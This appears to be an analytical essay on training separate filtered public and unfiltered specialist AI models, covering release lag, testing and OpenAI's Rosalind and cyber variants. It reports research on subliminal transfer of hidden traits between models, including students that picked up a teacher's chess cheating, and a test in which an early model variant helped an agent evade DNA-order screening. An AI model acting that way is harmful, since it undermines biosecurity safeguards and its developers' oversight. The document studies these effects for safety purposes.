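Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model to be obsessed with, for example, cats and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They then trained a student model on those numbers, and the student sometimes acquired the obsession. This happened only when the two models shared a base model. They proposed that if two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs, on any topic, tends to move its weights in the same direction.

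Later studies also found that a shared base matters, but their results differ on whether transfer requires one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found some transfer from Qwen to Llama. When a Qwen model wrote the numbers, a Llama student named cats in a few per cent of its answers, compared with 57–80% for a Qwen student.

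*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the case of a filtered and an unfiltered model. They trained student models on numbers from teacher models that preferred a certain animal, then counted how many students ended up preferring that animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives the typical rise in those students' probability of naming the animal.

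| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and text | 37% | 2.5 points |

Unlike the OLMo pairs, a duplicate run and the first run would share nearly all their training text, so transfer might be somewhat stronger than in those rows. Branching probably makes hidden transfer easier still, because the two models are almost the same.

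Different starting weights may not prevent preferences from passing between models if the developer uses on-policy distillation. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with this method, preferences passed between models with different starting weights and training text, and sharing a base did not consistently strengthen the transfer. Most of these experiments used models of 160 million parameters and tested trivial preferences, so the strength of the effect in a flagship model is unknown.

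Hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more contagious, is very different from a preference, such as liking cats. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills, like preferences, can pass from a teacher model to a student through unrelated text. The researchers trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's unrelated text. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. This worked only when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A student trained on the text alone learned only the answer format.

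Skills transferred more easily when the student already partly had them. One student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60% after it was trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The accuracy of a student from a different base model did not change. In another test, students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58% of games, up from 11% before the training.

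Nobody appears to have tested whether a large body of facts can pass through unrelated text, and the random-network result suggests that it would be difficult. A disposition seems more likely to pass. A specialist model that readily answers questions about dangerous pathogens might make a public model more willing to answer them too, even if the training data contained only computer code. If a developer badly wants something from the specialist, it should pass on filtered text and withhold the token probabilities. The simplest rule is to pass on nothing, but then the developer has to teach the public model separately anything useful that the specialist learns first.

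### Two groups of users

After release, the public model gets far more user feedback than the specialist one. Cursor, for example, trains Composer on real user interactions by deploying versions of the model in its product during training. A developer with a mass-market product can do this on a scale that a specialist programme cannot match.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an update has raised the share of satisfactory answers from 80% to 81%. A standard rule for comparing two versions is that each needs about

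n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

ratings, where p is the share of satisfactory answers and d is the difference to detect. Here that comes to 25,600 ratings per version. If 10,000 specialists each have ten conversations a week and rate 1% of them, they produce 1,000 ratings a week, and the comparison takes about a year. At the same rates, 100 million members of the public would settle it in under an hour.

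Specialists can partly make up for their smaller numbers with better feedback. The developer learns more from a virologist who explains why an experimental plan would fail than from thousands of thumbs-up clicks. It could also pay experts to write tasks and grade answers. But a bank may not want to share transcripts about security flaws in its network, and the most useful corrections in virology are likely to contain withheld knowledge. The developer cannot use such corrections to train the public model, but it can use the public's feedback on coding, writing and general reasoning to improve the specialist model.

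The two groups of users also need different refusal policies. The developer can let the public model refuse some harmless virology questions, particularly ones it could not have answered well. The specialist model has to answer most of these questions, but its greater knowledge makes it more dangerous when it answers a request it should have refused. It still needs some limits because vetting confirms who a user is but doesn't establish the purpose of each request.

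The same model can apply different refusal policies to different users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk. A developer could similarly train a specialist model to vary its refusals by user, so that a biologist cleared for one family of viruses does not automatically get help with all of them.

### Testing both models

A safety test measures a particular set of weights with particular safeguards around it, but some results carry over from one model to the other. If the specialist model cannot complete a dangerous task, the filtered public model probably cannot either, because it knows less. This inference holds only for ability, and only while the public model is no better at reasoning or using tools. Results about refusals do not carry over, even between two versions of the same model.

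SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tests models independently, demonstrated this with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) with different safeguards. One test asks an AI agent to evade the screening that companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA.

| Variant | Requests refused |
|---|---|
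| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| External classifiers off, early version | 2.1% |
| External classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Full production safeguards, three configurations | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request with the classifiers off, so testers might reasonably have assumed this one would too. OpenAI supplied the updated version after SecureBio reported the problem. The variants with production safeguards had refused everything throughout, so tests of the public product alone would not have revealed the problem. SecureBio points out that a developer may turn the classifiers off for trusted users, so vetted specialists might receive a configuration much like the one that had the weakness.

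The four variants in SecureBio's comparison hardly differed in ability, scoring between about 59% and 62% on a test of practical virology. This suggests that a developer can measure ability once per checkpoint but has to measure refusals for every configuration. With two base models, the developer would have to measure ability twice, once for each.

Interpreting refusal rates also requires reading the answers, which takes longer than counting refusals. In some cases the early version replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still helped with the evasion. This lowered the immediate risk, but a user could have applied the same method to the original sequence.

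A high refusal rate can be a fault in a specialist model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes BioTIER, a test made up of harmless, dual-use and high-risk prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the harmless ones. A public model can reasonably refuse many of the dual-use prompts, but vetted biologists need those questions answered. A developer can use the same test for both models if it sets a different target for each.

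Test results also go out of date. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% within three months, because Google had added safeguards outside the model. The developer can save some work by reusing old attacks, as OpenAI did when it rechecked Astra against jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing before running new automated attacks. Attacks collected against the public model would be a good starting point for testing the specialist, but testers would need new ones for virology, where the public model has less hazardous knowledge to extract.

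SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report 18 days later, on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days after that. If the same testers had to finish with the public model before starting on a specialist one, testing alone could add two or three weeks to the lag.

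## Release schedules and the capability cost of delay

A wait of two or three weeks for testers is small compared with the delay a second pretraining run could cause. A simple model of what a delay costs is

lag = extra pretraining time + extra post-training time + extra testing time

capability deficit = lag × the frontier's rate of progress

Only time after the public model's release counts toward the lag. If both models go through post-training at the same time, that stage adds nothing to the lag, however long it takes.

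### How fast the frontier moves

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures the rate of progress. Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score per model, giving more credit for success on harder tests. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Globaia explains that only the differences between scores are meaningful, and that older scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI refits the index.

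Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At 14 points a year, a model released two months late would be about 2.3 points behind, and one released six months late would be 7 points behind. Seven points is roughly the gap between GPT-5.2 Pro, which had the top score in December 2025, and Claude Fable 5, which had it in June 2026. A 2.3-point gap is hard to detect from one pair of scores, because the 90% interval for a single recent model is often five points wide.

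The overall score also doesn't show differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored two points lower overall but three points higher on software engineering, which would matter more to a network defender.

The slope of 14 points a year may now be too low. Epoch AI fitted it to models released up to June 2026, and extending the line gives a best score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. That score is about five months ahead of the line. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Fable 5.2, the frontier gained 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year, although a slope drawn between two chosen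 models is weak evidence.

### If progress has doubled

In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The study is based on internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimates that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on its own version of the index, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

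The table applies these multipliers to Epoch AI's 14 points a year:

| Lag | 14 points a year | 1.4 times as fast | 1.9 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 months | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 6 months | 7.0 | 9.8 | 13.3 |
| 12 months | 14.0 | 19.6 | 26.6 |

The last column may overstate how much capability a lag loses. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning arrived, and that Anthropic's may have done the same a year later. The 14-point slope already includes OpenAI's speed-up. On this reading, Anthropic caught up with a steadily improving frontier, and multiplying the frontier's rate by 1.9 partly double-counts the same improvement.

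But Anthropic's models are now at or near the frontier. If the company keeps its lead and its new speed, the frontier will move at Anthropic's rate, whatever caused the speed-up. A specialist line at Anthropic would have to match that rate in any case to keep up with the company's own public models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's public data and puts the new rate at about 29 points a year on Anthropic's version of the index.

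If AI progress accelerates further, the same lag would mean a larger capability gap each year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it growing over the next year. AI assistance might also shorten the lag, for example by automating some of the specialist's post-training. It would shorten a pretraining run less, if the recipe and the number of chips are fixed.

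### Scheduling two runs

Suppose a developer has one training cluster, and a pretraining run takes the whole cluster three months. The developer can train the public model first and the specialist second, or train both at once on half the cluster each, which takes six months. Branching adds about 5% to pretraining, so it would occupy the cluster for only another five days.

| Schedule | Public model finishes | Specialist finishes | Points lost by public model | Points lost by specialist |
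|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public first, then specialist | Month 3 | Month 6 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Cluster split in half | Month 6 | Month 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Two full clusters | Month 3 | Month 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Branching | Month 3 | Five days later | 0 | 0.2 |

The losses are measured against a frontier that advances 14 points a year from month 3. Splitting the cluster gives the two models equal capability, but only by delaying the public one. Training the public model first doesn't delay the specialist, which finishes in month 6 either way, so a developer with one cluster should do that unless it has promised to release both models together.

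Training in sequence also occupies the cluster from month 3 to month 6. If the cluster is fixed in size and constantly in use, duplicating every run would halve the number of public base models the developer can train.

The richest developers can use more than one cluster of this size. A run of 400 million GPU-hours spread over three months needs about 180,000 H100s, or 15% of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A developer with that much computing power can train both models at once if it can connect enough chips in two places, and the lag then comes mainly from post-training and testing. An 18-day wait for testers would set capability back by about 0.7 points.

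When the two models are trained one after the other, longer runs leave the second further behind. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer that started later could use better algorithms and chips. At a rate of 14 points a year, a nine-month duplicate run after a nine-month public run would leave the specialist model 10.5 points behind.

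The same reasoning makes an exact duplicate unattractive. Epoch AI's median estimate is that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a recipe three months newer would need about 24% less compute. The developer would be tempted to use the newer recipe for the specialist, but that would produce a different model, which would need its own experiments and bring its own unexpected results in post-training.

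A developer could save money by rebuilding the specialist only at every second new base model. If new bases come yearly, the specialist has the newest base for one year and a base twelve months older the next, so its base is six months older on average. In general, with a new base every T months, a rebuild at every kth one and a build lag of b months,

average age gap = T × (k − 1) / 2 + b

A three-month build lag raises the average gap from six months to nine. If all progress came from new bases, that gap would lower capability by 10.5 points on average, and by considerably more just before each rebuild. But some progress comes from post-training, which the developer can also apply to an older base.

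### New bases and smaller upgrades

OpenAI and Anthropic release new flagships much more often than once a year. These are their main releases from February to July 2026, with Epoch AI's scores:

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) | Claude Opus 4.6 (155.0) |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 (156.5) | |
| 16 April | | Claude Opus 4.7 (155.9) |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 (158.7) | |
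| 28 May | | Claude Opus 4.8 (157.7) |
| 9 June | | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) | |
| 24 July | | Claude Opus 5 (161.6) |

OpenAI's releases were about seven weeks apart on average and Anthropic's about six, so a specialist that finished three months late would be about two releases behind. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

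Neither company appears to have disclosed which of these releases started from a new base. The best candidate is the Mythos class, which includes Fable 5. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the class, belongs to a new tier larger than Opus. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* infers that Mythos is about five times larger because its price is about five times higher. Both arguments are indirect, since a developer can set prices for other reasons, but a model of a different size would need its own pretraining run.

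Some of the smaller steps probably needed only post-training. dprkay noticed that two unnamed models in METR's data share dates with public models and scored within 1.7 points of them. Each unnamed model and its public counterpart are probably checkpoints of the same pretrained model.

DeepSeek built R1, its first major reasoning model, on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, mainly by adding reinforcement learning. V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's index, and R1, released less than a month later, scores 139.7. That 6.6-point gain is equivalent to nearly six months of frontier progress.

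A bigger base can produce a similar gain. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large non-reasoning model, scored 137.6 in February 2025, about eight points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. It was still five points below o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier. A specialist on an old base with current post-training could therefore be closer to the frontier than the age of its base suggests.

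Jumps like these don't fit a model of lag that assumes steady progress. Fable 5 scored 4.8 points above Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released twelve days earlier. The trend predicts a gain of about half a point over that time, so a specialist still on the older model would have lost ten times as much as the lag formula implies. By contrast, GPT-5.4 came four weeks after GPT-5.3 Codex and scored only 0.3 points higher. Mowshowitz (2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, though he thinks the internal models rule that out.

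The formula therefore gives a reasonable long-run average but a poor estimate for any particular month. A developer that cannot duplicate every model should prioritize those that bring a large jump in capability.

### Adding one model's post-training to another

When only the post-training has improved, the developer may be able to copy the improvement to the specialist without repeating it. The difference between the public model's weights before and after post-training is itself a list of numbers. In principle, the developer can add that list to another base model of the same shape:

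upgraded specialist = specialist base + (public model after post-training − public base)

This takes almost no compute. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried it on Meta's Llama 3.0 and 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters. The test most relevant to a specialist line took the post-training changes from the newer model and added them to the older base:

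| Test | Llama 3.0 base | Llama 3.0, own post-training | Llama 3.0 base plus 3.1's changes | Llama 3.1, own post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 55.6 | 81.1 | 82.8 | 86.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 17.3 | 28.8 | 44.7 | 50.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.7 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 72.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 34.5 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 80.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 22.3 | 31.5 | 25.9 | 31.3 |

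The older base gained most of the newer model's improvement in competition mathematics without any training. But it scored lower in science than it had with its own post-training, so a developer would have to check each subject separately.

The method works only when the two bases are close. Lin and colleagues demonstrated this with five checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its pretraining had a long first stage on general web text and a shorter second stage on high-quality and specialist text. Lin and colleagues trained each checkpoint on the same mathematics problems, then added the resulting changes to the other checkpoints. Before these changes, the final checkpoint scored 65.5 on school mathematics.

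| Source of the changes added to the final checkpoint | Score |
|---|---|
| Early in the first stage | 19.6 |
| Middle of the first stage | 17.3 |
| End of the first stage | 70.3 |
| Middle of the second stage | 77.1 |
| None (trained directly on the problems) | 75.5 |

Changes from a nearby checkpoint worked slightly better than direct training, while changes from a distant one ruined the model. Lin and colleagues explain this pattern through "linear mode connectivity". Two models have this property if every point on the straight line between their weights also gives a model that works well. Without it, an adjustment that helps one model can disrupt the other, because the same weight has a different function in each.

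This also favours branching, because a branched specialist should stay close to the public base. But the changes from the end of the first stage, before OLMo 2 trained on specialist text, gave only about half the gain of direct training. A long branch might have the same problem. These checkpoints all came from a single run. A duplicate run from new random weights would be further away than any of them, so simply adding the changes would probably fail.

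*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) proposes a method for models that are less closely matched. It builds on "re-basin" techniques, which rearrange one network's units to line up with another's before combining the two networks. Models with different numbers of layers are harder to match, so the paper suggests removing layers from the deeper model or repeating the last block of the shallower one. A duplicate has the same number of layers as the public model, but a new flagship may have a different number from the previous generation's specialist.

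Even an imperfect transfer can save time if the developer then trains the model further. Lin and colleagues added the damaging changes from early in pretraining to the final OLMo 2 checkpoint, then trained it on the mathematics problems. It scored 78.6, three points more than direct training alone achieved. Models that started from transferred changes also generally learned faster. This could shorten the specialist's reinforcement learning, which otherwise has to repeat every attempt. However, the experiments were small, and reinforcement learning changes much more in a frontier model than its performance on school mathematics.

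Adding the public model's changes would also copy its refusals about viruses, which the developer would have to train away before testing the result as a new model.

### When a late specialist is still better

Lin and colleagues also tested whether an older specialist can beat a newer general model. They trained Llama 3.0 on instructions in three languages and compared it with Llama 3.1, which Meta released three months later. The scores are from a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in each language, where guessing would score 25%.

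| Language | Llama 3.0 | Llama 3.0 with language training | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 30.8 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| Malagasy | 23.1 | 30.8 | 27.6 |
| Sinhala | 23.3 | 29.0 | 33.0 |

The older specialist won in Turkish and Malagasy but lost in Sinhala. In Sinhala, language training added 5.7 points, while the new general model gained 9.7 without it. Several of these scores are close to guessing, and training on a language is not the same as restoring withheld knowledge, but the same comparison applies to a late unfiltered model. It beats a current filtered one when

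K > w × r × L

The specialist at least breaks even as long as its lag in years, L, is no more than K / (w × r). Here K is the number of points the withheld knowledge adds on the user's task, r is the frontier's rate of progress in index points a year, and w is the number of points the task score rises for each index point.

If the withheld knowledge adds 10 points on a test of practical virology and each index point adds half a point, the unfiltered model keeps its advantage until general progress reaches 20 index points. That takes about 17 months at 14 index points a year, or nine months if progress is 1.9 times as fast. If the task is instead writing software to analyse the results, and withheld knowledge adds one point and each index point adds two, the advantage lasts 13 days, or seven at the faster rate. These values of K and w are invented, and nobody seems to have measured either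 for a frontier model.

The example still shows a difference between two kinds of work. Some questions, such as whether anyone has tested a particular mutation and what it did, are limited by knowledge. Better reasoning can't answer them without the facts, so an old unfiltered model can remain useful for years unless the public model can find those facts in documents. Other work, such as planning a long experiment, finding a mistake in an analysis or keeping track of a large software project, is limited by general ability. A current public model is likely to be better at this work even if it knows less virology.

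A lot of professional work seems to be of the second kind. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. Even the two that topped the capabilities index fell short, and not because they lacked the biology that a filter would withhold. For tasks like these, each further gain in general ability still matters.

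A delay in releasing the unfiltered model probably matters more for cybersecurity than for virology. Finding a flaw in a large program takes long stretches of coding and testing, which new models keep getting better at, and many of the facts about the program are in its code. A virologist may depend more on published results that were left out of the filtered model's training data. She could also use both models, the older unfiltered one for questions about the virus and the current public one for programming.

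## How specialist models have fared against general ones

No frontier developer appears to have made a duplicate training run, so nobody can yet observe how quickly one falls behind. But OpenAI has offered specialist versions of its flagship models to vetted customers since April 2026, and their release dates can be used to measure any lag behind the flagships. Some companies have also pretrained separate models for a single field, and the best-known attempt went badly.

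### GPT-Rosalind's release dates

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, on 16 April 2026, followed by Rosalind-5.5 on 3 June and Rosalind-6 on 30 October. How far each version lagged depends on which general model it came from. Rosalind-5.5 certainly came from GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes it as "incrementally trained" from that model, so OpenAI trained the finished flagship further on life-sciences data.

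The other two are less certain. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names no base model for the first version, but compares it with GPT-5.4, the flagship at the time. Rosalind-6 presumably belongs to the GPT-6 family, which includes the flagship, Astra, and the smaller models Sol and Luna. The table assumes GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Specialist | Released | General model | Lag | Next flagship |
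|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 16 April | GPT-5.4, 5 March (assumed) | 42 days | GPT-5.5, 7 days later |
| Rosalind-5.5 | 3 June | GPT-5.5, 23 April | 41 days | GPT-5.6 Sol, 36 days later |
| Rosalind-6 | 30 October | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September (assumed) | 57 days | GPT-6.2 Astra, 18 days later |

On these assumptions, OpenAI takes six to eight weeks to turn a flagship model into a specialist model, including any testing the specialist needed. That is much shorter than the three months of pretraining in the earlier scheduling example.

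Those lags understate how long customers spent behind the frontier. OpenAI does not appear to have made a Rosalind from GPT-5.6, so between 9 July and 30 October the newest Rosalind was based on an outdated flagship. In the 215 days from the first Rosalind launch to the release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the newest Rosalind shared its base with OpenAI's newest flagship for only 61 days.

Epoch AI's capability index gives a rough estimate of the gap, assuming each Rosalind has the same general ability as the model it came from. The first Rosalind fell 2.2 points behind when GPT-5.5 came out. Rosalind-5.5 was 2.4 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and then about 7 points behind GPT-6 Astra. The gap averaged about 3 points over the 215 days, including days when there was none. The lag formula predicts 1.8 points from an average lag of 47 days and progress of 14 points a year. Skipping a generation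 accounts for much of the difference, and the large jump to GPT-6 Astra increased the effect of the skip.

### What the extra biology training added

OpenAI compared Rosalind-5.5 with GPT-5.5 on four of its own tests. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* gives the scores for three, and the system card reports a gain of 4.6 points on the fourth, LifeSciBench.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 | Rosalind-5.5 |
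|---|---|---|---|
| Labwork Bench | How changes to a real laboratory protocol affect the result | 55.8% | 63.2% |
| LifeSciBench | Research tasks from working life scientists | 58.8% | 63.4% |
| MedChemBench | Turning molecules into useful drugs | 25.1% | 27.5% |
| GeneBench | Long analyses of genomic data | 20.4% | 21.6% |

Rosalind's improvement on Labwork Bench is substantial, and OpenAI used unpublished data for that test, so neither model could have memorised the answers. On GeneBench, Rosalind scored only about 6% higher but used 31% fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Rosalind* product page advertises a 53.7% increase in performance per token on GeneBench, most of which comes from the saving in tokens.

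According to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 graded benchmark answers using expert-written rubrics. Any preference it has for its own style probably matters little when comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-Rosalind, which was trained from it. It could matter more in the comparisons with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.3, which GPT-Rosalind also beat on LifeSciBench. That ranking did not include Anthropic's models.

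The first Rosalind had a more mixed record against its general counterpart. It beat GPT-5.4 on six of the eleven tasks in LABBench2, a test of research skills such as finding literature and designing protocols. It improved most at designing the DNA and enzymes needed for cloning. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* reports that it passed 75.1% of BixBench, a bioinformatics test, the highest published score at the time. For another test, the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished RNA sequences and 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of ten Rosalind submissions ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what a sequence does and around the 84th at generating new ones. This result is impressive, but it is weak evidence for specialisation without a general model's score on the same task.

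A new flagship model may raise scores more than the specialist training did. Going from GPT-5.5 to Rosalind-5.5 raised the MedChemBench score by about a tenth. In November, OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced a version of MedChemBench with 99 cases from early drug discovery. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Leads MedChemBench With 84.5% Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored under 59% on this version and GPT-6 Astra scored 83.3%. That is a relative increase of more than 40% between two models released eight weeks apart.

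The June and November scores are probably not directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that in September, when Rosalind was still built on GPT-5.5, a medicinal chemist would have done better with GPT-6 Astra on questions it would answer. SecureBio found something similar when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, with OpenAI's content filters off. Sol, which was first released to selected organisations 23 days after Rosalind-5.5 came out, scored higher than any model SecureBio had previously tested on three of its four biology knowledge benchmarks.

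### A biology specialist that is weaker at virology

Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all but one of the tests related to biological and chemical weapons. The exception was virology troubleshooting, which tests whether a model can identify the likely causes of a failed experiment and the fixes for it. OpenAI explains that it did not specifically train Rosalind-5.5 on virology or on creating biological threats. OpenAI also expected Rosalind-5.5 to do worse than GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computation per question.

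So Rosalind, the life-sciences specialist, is slightly worse than the general model, GPT-5.5, in a subject that a hazard filter would be likely to target. OpenAI describes the additional training data only as related to beneficial life-sciences capability, which doesn't suggest that it restored text a filter had removed from GPT-5.5's training data. Rosalind's history is therefore good evidence about parity over time, and about parity outside biology, where OpenAI reports that its abilities are comparable to GPT-5.5's. It provides almost no evidence about whether further training can restore withheld virology knowledge in a frontier model.

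A virologist does gain a model that refuses less often. OpenAI trained Rosalind-5.5 to answer sophisticated biology questions that GPT-5.5 sometimes refuses. OpenAI also runs no automated monitor that blocks Rosalind's answers as the model writes them. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, and it keeps GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks. Otherwise, OpenAI relies on choosing its customers carefully and watching for abuse afterwards.

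To get access, according to The Decoder, an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have proper controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI first verifies businesses and screens them for compliance problems. Customers must manage the risk from their own staff and remove access for people who no longer need the model. OpenAI can ask a customer for more information, narrow its access or revoke it.

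At first only qualified companies in the United States could apply. In May OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access for vetted developers and American government partners, and OpenAI later opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide. Use did not count against customers' credits during the research preview, which ended on 11 September. Published prices took effect on 5 October. On 15 October OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* offered sponsored access to eligible university laboratories. These laboratories are among the users least able to afford the full cost of a duplicate run, so OpenAI seems to have reached the same conclusion about charging them.

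### Tests that Rosalind could inherit

The lag may have been short partly because OpenAI did not have to repeat every test. It published no new results for abilities outside biology, because it considered them comparable to GPT-5.5's and had given both models the same general safety training. It also relied on the assessment of GPT-5.5 for AI self-improvement, the risk that a model could greatly speed up AI research. The extra training data was unrelated to that subject. OpenAI did check cybersecurity, where Rosalind-5.5 performed at or below GPT-5.5's level.

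This is reasonable for abilities, since a modest amount of biology training is unlikely to make a model a much better AI researcher. It is less safe for refusals, because OpenAI deliberately changed how readily the model answers difficult biology questions, and that change could spread to other subjects.

A duplicate run could inherit much less. Its developer would start from new random weights and repeat every stage, so the developer could not assume from the shared recipe alone that the specialist behaves like the public model. A branched specialist would fall in between, because it has the same pretrained base but needs its own post-training unless the developer branches from the finished public model, as OpenAI did with Rosalind-5.5.

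A developer of specialist models also has to devise new biology tests for each generation, because a stronger base model may have abilities that the old tests didn't measure. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists four tests that were not in the June card. They cover the shells of viruses used in gene therapy, the function of the human protein SHP2, the ability of coronaviruses to enter cells, and the joint evolution of plasmids and the viruses that infect bacteria.

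### OpenAI's cybersecurity variants

OpenAI also has a line of models for network defenders. It released GPT-5.4-Cyber before the first Rosalind, so no more than six weeks after GPT-5.4. A GPT-5.5 version followed, then GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was out by 11 August, at most 33 days after the general release of GPT-5.6. The list of updates on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page shows a system card for GPT-6 Cyber two places above the one for Rosalind-6. If the newest entries come first, the GPT-6 Cyber card was published at least eight weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

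These dates resemble Rosalind's, except that OpenAI did not skip GPT-5.6 in the cyber line. This difference fits the earlier argument that delay harms defenders more in cybersecurity than in virology, although OpenAI may have had other reasons.

Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that the specialist model completed 95% of a set of security requests, while GPT-5.6 with its standard safeguards completed 1.5%. A defender who needs a working attack to demonstrate a flaw would find the public version nearly useless for that job, however capable it is.

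GPT-5.6-Cyber also beat both GPT-5.6 Sol and the GPT-5.5 cyber model on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Some of its lead over Sol may come from refusing fewer tasks, since a refusal counts as a failure. Its lead over the older specialist is better evidence of progress in ability. OpenAI's researchers then used the new model to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could have chained them to escape the browser's sandbox. Google has fixed the issue.

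The gap between 95% and 1.5% of requests completed comes from safeguards, so a second pretraining run would not narrow it. A developer can relax safeguards for vetted users without retraining the base model. Filtering would add a gap in knowledge, but neither of OpenAI's specialist lines is evidence of how large it would be.

### BloombergGPT

Rosalind gets its general ability from a flagship. Bloomberg, the financial data company, instead pretrained its own model. *BloombergGPT* (Wu et al., 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters. The dataset had about 700 billion tokens, roughly half financial text and half general, and the model trained on 569 billion of them. Training took 512 Nvidia A100 chips about 53 days, or some 650,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $1.3 million, not counting staff or experiments.

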